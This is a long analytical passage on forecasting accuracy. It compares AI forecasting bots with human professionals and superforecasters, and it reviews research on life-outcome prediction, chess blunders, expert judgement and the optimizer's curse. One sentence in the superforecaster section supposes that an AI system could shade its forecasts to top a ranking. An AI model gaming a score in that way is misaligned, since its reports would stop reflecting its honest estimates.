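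If capability removes modelling errors, AI forecasts in such contests should keep improving. If errors return in messy domains, progress should be slower in forecasting than in mathematics, because world events depend on people, politics and unrecorded facts. If much of the error is irreducible, progress should eventually stop, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stop near the level of trained people.

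### What a forecasting score means

The share of forecasts that turn out right is weak evidence of forecasting skill by itself. In a tournament for AI forecasters that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as No, so always answering No would have been right about two thirds of the time. The Brier score has a similar weakness because it depends on how predictable the questions are.

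Metaculus therefore compares forecasters on the same questions. On each question, the head-to-head score of forecaster A against forecaster B is

100 × ln(A's probability / B's probability)

where each probability is the one that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means that they did equally well. A surprising outcome lowers both probabilities, so much of the question's difficulty cancels out.

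Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and B says 60% while A says 50%. A scores −18 if the event happens and +22 if it doesn't, so on average A loses about 2 points per question. A 2-point lead is therefore quite valuable, since it can mean being ten percentage points closer to the true probability on every question. But a single question moves the score by much more than 2 points, so detecting such a lead takes many questions.

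### Professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has used this score to compare AI forecasting programs (bots) with its Pros, people it selects for their accuracy and clear reasoning. A bot usually combines one or more language models with software that searches for news and merges several forecasts into one.

In the spring 2026 round, ten Pros answered 99 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on 198 other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the 99 it shared with the Pros. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

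The table shows the bot team's average score per question. The figures up to spring come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and the summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval is approximated from the reported p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
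| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was less than 1%, far too small to distinguish from luck.

The gap between bots and the best human forecasters almost disappeared between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. There are no results from between those dates, so we can't tell whether this happened suddenly. In mid-2025 Metaculus saw "no clear trend" in the first four results, and it was reasonable then to conclude that bots had stalled well below the best people.

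Better language models were probably not the only cause. Bot makers apparently also became much better at getting accurate forecasts out of the models. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give a model some news and a short prompt. One of them won the bot tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th.

The Pros still had some advantages in spring. According to Metaculus, they beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though these samples were small. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot in spring, but only four Pros did in summer.

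Adding more bots to a team helped only up to a point. In summer the ten-bot team was almost level with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Averaging should remove erratic errors, so a drop this large suggests that the weaker bots tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten reported that in July Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In September AI systems took the top two places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won the Cup before.

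This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because with so few questions and so many entrants, a winner needs luck as well as skill. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville compared such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, whose bots were doing well.

De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. His reason for changing his mind bears on the claim that errors return in messy domains. He had thought forecasting relied heavily on judgement people acquire by living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, and for one question Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

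If he is right, some domains are messy for people partly because looking things up takes effort. That part of the messiness should shrink for a system that reads quickly in every language, but the part that comes from facts nobody has written down would remain.

### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Shortly before an earlier update, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

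Half of the questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

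This comparison rests on little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered different questions. The institute has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of the two sets, and warns that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair. A reader of the earlier update pointed out that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which suggests that the test was too hard on AI.

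The Metaculus series also showed rough parity, without ForecastBench's old baseline or isolated forecasters, so the ForecastBench result is less likely to be merely a product of its design. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results do not appear to be out yet.

### Forecasters against market prices

For each market question, entrants on ForecastBench also see the market price, which is itself a forecast. In an August analysis in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market, and that none did reliably better after allowing for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

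ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index where higher is better. Dominus calculated the index score an entrant would get by just submitting the price it was shown.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% to everything | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
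| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The simple models' forecasts on these questions were almost useless without the price. When they were given it, copying it would have produced better forecasts than adjusting it.

The count of 442 is somewhat harsh because it compares entrants with the price on the day forecasts were due, while the price they were shown was ten days older. When Dominus compared the 273 entries on the public leaderboard with the older price, 204 did no better than copying it, and about a quarter did better. Prices for half of the questions were also within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so forecasters had little room to improve on them.

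Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. If many AI forecasters work this way, they match superforecasters partly by using what traders know, and their own models of the world may be worse than their scores suggest.

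There is some evidence that AI can do better. Astral Codex Ten describes a founder who reported that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such profits would be compatible with Dominus's result, because traders can choose their bets and ForecastBench entrants cannot. Suppose that 95 of 100 prices are exactly right and five are wrong by ten percentage points. A trader who can identify those five can make good money, but correcting them would improve the average Brier score by only 0.0005, compared with the market's score of about 0.077 on ForecastBench. A benchmark would need a very large number of questions to detect that difference.

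### A floor near human level, or a trend passing through it

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but they did not predict that it would remain worse. A system that starts far below human level has to reach that level whether it then stops there or goes on to surpass it, so parity is consistent with both their prediction and its opposite. Parity does count against the idea that AI must stay well behind people in messy domains.

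Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, proposes using AI's future progress to test how much room people had to improve at forecasting. If AI levels off at or slightly above the best human forecasters, there may be a limit to forecasting accuracy that people have nearly reached. If AI keeps improving at the same rate, people were far from any such limit. In July 2026 he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year.

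His figures show why it is too early to tell. On a rough scale that sets GPT-4 at 0, he put the best AI forecasters at 30, professional human superforecasters at 35 and the world's best team at 40 to 50. AI models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. If the best AI forecasters kept gaining at this rate, they would match the professionals around the end of 2026 and reach about 41 by July 2027. Since the trend already leads to parity in late 2026, only later results can distinguish the two possibilities.

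Only one change has been measured since parity, from spring to summer 2026. The bot team's score rose by about one point, which Wilson found was not significant (p = 0.784). These figures imply a 95% interval for the change of roughly −6 to +8 points. Four months of the trend would add about 3.6 points, though the two scales are only approximately equivalent. Both that gain and zero are well inside the interval.

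A small lead will take a long time to detect. Judging from the spring results, scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, distinguishing a true lead of 2 points from zero would take more than 300 questions, or over three seasons of 99 questions each. A lead of 5 points might show after about 50 questions. We should soon know whether AI is pulling far ahead, but a plateau slightly above human level would be hard to distinguish from one exactly at human level.

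De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If people improve by using the systems they compete against, the gap between people and AI could stay near zero even as both become much more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor allow people "simple automated tools" in their prediction, but it is unclear whether a leading AI model counts as one. Testing for a floor therefore requires comparing systems with a fixed baseline, such as an old model answering new questions, as well as with people.

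The contests also don't show how low forecasting error could go. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question has a Brier score of 0.25. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Metaculus's Pros beat this by 0.13, scoring about 0.12. The gain in the study of American football games was only 0.04, so world events are much more predictable than closely matched games. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires most of the remaining 0.12 to be irreducible, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

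Their prediction was also narrower than these contests. Metaculus's questions cover everything from petrol prices to nuclear risks, and the published breakdown groups them by form, not subject. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch argues that nobody has properly compared AI systems with superforecasters on geopolitics, policy and other fields where data are sparse. Hatch, who represents Good Judgment, wants such a contest, with both sides given the same questions, information and starting time.

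Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters expect AI to do worse on such questions than on sports, weather or finance. In July, Alexander similarly guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better elsewhere.

### Distant and unprecedented events

All the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months. We know much less about forecasts of events that are decades away or unprecedented.

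Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the number of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters using the same evidence and similar reasoning can make the same mistake. Those AI systems will be long obsolete by the time anyone can check their forecasts.

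He also asked for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The two systems' forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports efforts to secure such a treaty, did not accept these figures because he thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. He admitted that rejecting them looked bad. No realistic record could settle which system was closer, because at those probabilities a hundred comparable questions would produce only one or two treaties.

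The best evidence about forecasting unprecedented events comes from human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term threats to humanity that included 38 shorter-term questions, which had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than the educated public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

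These errors were biases, so averaging more forecasters of the same kind would not have removed them. AI forecasters might well make similar errors. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions but could be badly wrong for the few where the world is about to change quickly.

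### How well anyone can predict a child's life

A bot forecasting an election can keep reading the news until the question closes. Predicting a person's life outcomes from an old survey is a harsher test of how far better methods can compensate for missing information, because no such updates are available.

The largest such test was the Fragile Families Challenge, the competition behind the interviews with families such as Charles's. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described the results in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The competition used a study of 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. Teams received nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age 9, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship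 and whether it had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

The organisers measured accuracy as

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always guessing the average)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and guessing the average for every family gives an R² of 0. The best predictions reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, which cuts the typical error by about 11% compared with guessing the average. They reached only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which cuts the error by less than 3%.

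The 160 teams had thousands of variables to work with, but their best entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used four. Three of these described the mother (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9.

The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the method. The teams found the same children hard to predict, as one would expect if the survey lacked the information needed to predict them. But this doesn't prove that all the remaining error was irreducible. The teams had only about 2,000 families to learn from and 13,000 variables to relate to an outcome, so they could all have missed the same subtle patterns.

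Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and found support for the first explanation in at least some cases, such as Charles's. They concluded that people should expect this kind of unpredictability even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

### Life outcomes with richer data

Later researchers have had far more data. *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) used Danish government records covering about six million people. Its model, life2vec, treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job, a diagnosis or a change of address, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The model predicted who would die within the next four years with about 78% accuracy, on a test group in which half the people had died. It did better than the other methods tested, including the mortality tables that insurers use.

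This is a real improvement, but much of the uncertainty about individuals remains. Suppose the model correctly classifies 78% of those who will die and 78% of those who will survive, and that one person in a hundred dies within the period. Fewer than 4% of the people it flags as likely to die will do so, because survivors far outnumber those who die. The result also can't be compared directly with the Fragile Families scores, because the outcome and the measure of accuracy are different.

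Richer data can also mean a different kind of data, such as written text. In *Large Language Models Predict Cognition and Education Close to or Better than Genomics or Expert Assessment*, Wolfram (2025) used short essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at age 11 about the lives they imagined having at 25. A language model's analysis of the essays helped predict how far the children would go in education, and did so better than genetic data. The essays had existed for half a century, but earlier methods could extract much less information from them. Some of the error that seemed irreducible with those methods could therefore be reduced with a better one.

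Neither kind of data would have revealed Charles's later move to an online school. A system with information from that term could correct its forecast, but it would then be forecasting months ahead instead of six years.

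## What studies of human experts show about skill and difficulty

In most fields, nobody can say for certain whether an expert made the best decision available. Chess endings are an exception. For every position with six pieces or fewer, computers have worked backwards from the possible final positions to establish who wins, or whether the game is a draw, if both sides play perfectly. A program can therefore look up whether a move in one of these positions was a mistake.

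*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these tables to check 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by the world's strongest players in tournaments. A move counted as a blunder if it threw away a guaranteed win or draw.

### Hard positions and strong players

Anderson and colleagues measured a position's difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that are blunders. This share follows from the rules of chess, so it does not depend on who is playing. They then built a sample of amateur moves, half of them blunders, and trained a program to identify the blunders.

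| Information given to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Share of moves that are blunders | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

A player rated 1800 can expect to take about 97% of the points in games against a player rated 1200. Yet players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 when the stronger players faced positions where the share of possible moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher.

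A simple formula roughly fits the results. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. If a share b of the legal moves are blunders, the chance of a blunder is

b / (c(1 − b) + b)

The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these blunder rates.

| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
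|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 80% | 21% | 4% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

This is the formula used earlier for the success rates of AI systems, with ability equal to ln(c) and difficulty equal to ln(b / (1 − b)). The tournament players are 1.9 units above the amateurs in ability. That is outweighed by the 2.2-unit difference in difficulty between a position where half of moves are blunders and one where 90% are. The tournament players presumably also had more time, since the amateurs had three minutes each for a whole game, so skill alone may account for less than 1.9 units.

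Evidence from chess supports both the view that capability removes errors and the view that errors return on harder problems. At every level of difficulty, stronger players blunder less, by about the same proportion. But a very strong player in a dangerous position blunders more often than a weak player in a safe one.

Skill may matter more than the accuracy figures suggest, because how well a factor predicts blunders depends on how much it varies in the sample, and these positions ranged from nearly safe to nearly hopeless. When Anderson and colleagues compared moves made in the same position, for 25 common positions, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. A small advantage on each move can also decide a game that lasts dozens of moves.

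Having more time made little difference to the amateurs' blunder rate until the last ten seconds or so, when the rate rose steeply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in identical positions, probably because they hesitated when they did not know what to do. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that language models' errors became more erratic when the models reasoned for longer than usual.

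People were fairly good at recognising difficulty, but a program was better. In an online quiz, 720 chess enthusiasts saw pairs of positions and guessed which one had led to a blunder. They were right 69% of the time, while the program was right 79% of the time.

In several of the most common chess positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones. In each published example, the player could force a win and risked nothing worse than a draw, so the stronger players were not giving something up for a later advantage. Anderson and colleagues do not explain these cases. Experienced players may have learned a rule that works in most similar positions but fails in these, while weaker players never learned it. Such positions must be exceptions, since the overall blunder rate falls smoothly as ratings rise, but they show that skill does not reduce error on every task.

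### Which fields produce real experts

Most professions have no table of correct answers, and their members may not improve with experience. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly.

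Shanteau attributed experts' performance to the nature of their work. They did well where outcomes were predictable, where they could practise the same task repeatedly and get good feedback, and where what they were judging did not change. He thought this also explained why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied decisions had looked mostly at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics.

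The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposite sides of this disagreement. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly could not. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if two conditions hold:

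- The environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen.
- People can learn these regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

An environment can have regular patterns even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their choices reliably improve their chances. Nurses in a neonatal unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, using some cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical knowledge would have been misleading.

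Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but did not wash his hands between patients. Many of them fell ill because he had infected them, so as he practised he gathered more evidence for a false model of his own abilities.

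Experts' skill often drops sharply outside their familiar work. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is typical. This supports the premise in juggins's essay that skill generalises only to a limited extent, but it does not show how far a more capable agent's skill would transfer.

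They also conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. But some experts notice when a situation does not fit their model. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala retells one of Klein's cases. A fire lieutenant took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. His model of the house was wrong, but he knew enough about kitchen fires to recognise that this was not an ordinary one.

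### Knowing a lot and predicting little

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked how experts could know so much and predict so badly. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), they found that training improved predictions in some fields but professional experience added nothing. In some kinds of clinical assessment, for example, graduate students did better than novices and as well as professionals. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs.

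Simple statistical formulas often predicted better than the experts. Camerer and Johnson attribute this to experts' preference for rules about combinations of facts, such as considering an applicant who has both good grades and good test scores. Applying such a rule is easier than weighing every fact, and the rule makes a better story. But six facts form 15 pairs, so an expert can nearly always find a combination that seems to explain a past case, and may then apply it to cases it does not fit.

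More knowledge can make predictions worse. Yates, McDaniel and Brown studied stock price forecasts by finance students and considered why less trained forecasters sometimes beat better-trained ones. They suggested that training makes people respond to many cues unrelated to the price.

When experts do no better than novices, better performance may still be possible. *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) describes a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Pathologists examined tissue samples, recorded various features and rated the severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival. The pathologists had seen the useful information but had not combined it well, so much of their error was reducible.

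Experts also make errors because they are inconsistent. In a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and applied it to new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model added no knowledge to the clinician's usual approach, but applied it the same way every time.

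Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 comparisons between human judgment and formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63, people in eight, and the other 65 showed no clear difference. This is strong evidence that people are often less accurate than their information allows. It is weaker evidence that their information allows high accuracy, because in many of these tasks the formulas were often wrong too.

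### Political experts and superforecasters

The best-known evidence that experts predict badly comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to predict political and economic events for nearly 20 years (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). For each question, they rated the likelihood of three outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election.

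The experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to predict. They argue that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can tell how.

Tetlock's result does not establish their conclusion, though it may be right. His experts could have failed by combining useful information badly, as the pathologists did. They also had little chance to learn, since a forecast about the next decade gives feedback perhaps three or four times in a career.

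Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a later set of tournaments that tested shorter-range forecasts. They included hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Thousands of people took part in the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead. Each year, the organisers called the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

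*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analysed forecasts made 30 days before the answers were known. The scores below are for 140 questions that all the groups answered.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.19 |
| Always answering 20% | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams with training | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | 0.08 |

The second row, calculated for comparison, is the score of a constant forecast. Every question asked whether the status quo would change, and it did about 20% of the time. Someone who forecast 20% every time would have beaten the untrained individuals, who followed the news but must often have overreacted to it. The superforecasters' score was half that of the constant forecast, so skill made a large difference on questions that Tetlock's earlier work might have suggested were hopeless to forecast.

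Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but more slowly for skilled forecasters. According to Sotala, Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* found that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. It also says that forecasts of political events are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead but approach chance at three to five years. These results are compatible with Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about long-term forecasts, but show that this pessimism does not apply to forecasts a few months ahead.

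### Where the superforecasters' advantage came from

Satopää and colleagues asked whether superforecasters had better information or used it with less error. They separated three qualities of a set of forecasts, and a simple game illustrates all three. Somebody tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without other information, the right answer is 25%.

A forecaster estimating the chance that two fair coin tosses both land heads should say 0% after learning that the first landed tails and 50% after learning that it landed heads. This variation reflects information because it is correlated with the outcome. If the forecaster mistakenly reacts to an unrelated toss in the same way, the forecasts vary just as much but are not correlated with the outcome. Satopää and colleagues call this noise. It comes from the forecaster rather than the event, so it is closer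 to what earlier sections called variance than to irreducible error. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin favours heads will give forecasts that are too high on average, which is bias.

In one statistical model, about half of superforecasters' advantage over trained teams came from less noise, 30% from less bias and just under 20% from more information. The shares were almost the same for their advantage over untrained individuals.

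This was a surprise, because earlier accounts had emphasised superforecasters' skill at extracting subtle clues from the news. A short course in probability also worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce biases. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simply averaging people's forecasts works in nearly the same way.

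The share attributed to noise depends partly on how noise is defined. Overconfidence counts as noise in the model, though many people would call it a bias. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise term might include patterns the model fails to describe. The organisers chose the superforecasters for their past accuracy, so these figures describe how they differed from other people but cannot show what made them better.

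About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they gave too little probability to late surprises. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying to come first. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score if the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, but worsens it a lot if the event does happen. The same incentive could affect an AI system whose developers mainly want it to top a ranking.

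The same model's estimates also suggest that a forecaster with exactly the superforecasters' information, but no noise or bias, would have an expected Brier score about 23% lower than theirs. A good team can already get part of this improvement by averaging its members' forecasts, which removes much of their noise. A well-run team is therefore harder to improve on, unless a forecaster also finds information that the team lacks.

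### Better surgeons and sicker patients

In the forecasting tournaments, everyone in a comparison answered the same questions, but professionals seldom all work on the same problems. If hospitals send the hardest cases to their best surgeons, those surgeons may lose more patients than their colleagues do.

Suppose two surgeons each operate on 1,000 people. An average surgeon would lose 2% of routine patients and 10% of severely ill ones.

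| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patients | 900, of whom 27 die (3%) | 200, of whom 2 die (1%) |
| Severely ill patients | 100, of whom 15 die (15%) | 800, of whom 64 die (8%) |
| Overall death rate | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Deaths expected with an average surgeon | 28 | 84 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Surgeon B has a lower death rate with both kinds of patient but a higher death rate overall. The ranking reverses when each surgeon's actual deaths are divided by the number expected for the same patients, a form of risk adjustment. The overall death rate is an attempted-task error rate, while the rates within each row compare the surgeons at the same difficulty.

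Risk adjustment can only correct for differences that appear in the records. If surgeon B also receives the sickest of the severely ill patients, and nobody records how sick they are, the adjusted figure will still make B look worse than B is. Conversely, a surgeon who turns away patients who are risky for reasons the records omit will look better than they are. Claims like Reason's, that the best people make the worst errors, therefore need data on which cases those people took.

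Some researchers would judge experts by how they decide instead of by what happens to their patients. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes an approach that counts people as experts if they treat similar problems alike and different problems differently. This approach doesn't penalize doctors for bad luck, and it works where no test can confirm the diagnosis. But it measures only consistency, so the physician who spread typhoid might have counted as an expert.

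A company comparing two AI models' failure rates in daily use could make a similar adjustment using ratings of how demanding each task is, such as those by Zhou and colleagues.

### Whether this leaves room above humans

Sotala draws on much of this literature to ask how far AI could surpass people. Like the AI Futures Project, he accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to assume that people are close to them. He concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence.

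One of Sotala's main examples is the success of superforecasters, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects they were forecasting. They reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Sotala treats this figure with caution because it comes from an unnamed participant quoted in a newspaper, and the agencies have never confirmed it.

He thinks AI could copy and extend the superforecasters' methods. One superforecaster, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian rival and deliberate contamination after Arafat's death, and investigated what each would require.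 An AI could investigate all the possibilities at once and combine the results, whereas a person has to work through them one step at a time without losing sight of the whole question.

Sotala's argument is convincing about ordinary people and most experts. The pathologists, clinicians and untrained forecasters all made errors that they would have avoided by using the same information better. The argument is less convincing about the very best people, because the gap between superforecasters and everyone else does not show how much better than superforecasters it is possible to be. The calculation from Satopää and colleagues' estimates suggests that some improvement is possible, and in recent forecasting results AI systems roughly match the best people but have no clear lead.

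The studies also leave open how much of the difference between fields comes from the people in them. *Determinants of linear judgment*, which combines results from 78 papers, reports that people can achieve similar levels of cognitive performance in noisy and predictable environments. This suggests that people predict worse in noisy fields mainly because of the noise, not because they think less well there. If so, a more capable agent would gain less in those fields than one might expect from the experts' poor record.

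### What does not carry over to AI

Some limits on human experts come from how much one person can learn and experience in a career. Chess masters need about a decade of serious play to learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year for 30 years will see a complication that affects one patient in 2,000 about three times. A system trained on the records of a million operations would have about 500 examples of it. So an AI might learn from rare events even where human experts fail to.

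Human inconsistency is also a poor guide to AI errors. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to have the greatest advantage over people in very noisy environments, where people miss weak patterns or apply them unevenly, and in very predictable ones, where their attention occasionally lapses. AI systems make erratic errors too, but a user can run a system many times and average its answers, which is rarely practical with a surgeon.

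More practice cannot replace feedback. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether an assessment was right, and an AI doing the same work will not either unless someone collects the answers. Sotala cites a review which found that practice contributes more to skill in predictable activities. This should apply at least in part to machines, because it reflects what there is to learn as well as how people learn it.

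More cases would not have helped the typhoid doctor, since each new infection strengthened his belief that he could predict the disease. A system trained only on his notes would have learned to trust his predictions. With records from many hospitals, it might have discovered that unwashed hands were spreading the disease, but only if some doctors washed their hands and the records showed which ones did.

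## Errors that capability itself creates: wider search and stronger rivals

A better surgeon may lose more patients because hospitals send them harder cases. But a better agent can also make new errors when its subject is no harder, because it searches more options or faces stronger rivals.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so the estimate for the top option is usually too high.

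The article *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate contains an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The overestimate grows as the agent compares more options.

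| Equally good options compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86s |

Suppose a new agent's errors are half as large as the old agent's, but it compares 1,000 options instead of 10. The old agent overestimated its choice by 1.54 units on average. The new one overestimates its choice by half of 3.24 units, or about 1.6, which is slightly more even though its model is twice as accurate.

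Neither agent has lost anything, though, because all the options were equally good. When options differ in true value, wider search also finds better ones. In the next table, the true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one.

| Options | Error s | Winner's estimated value | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
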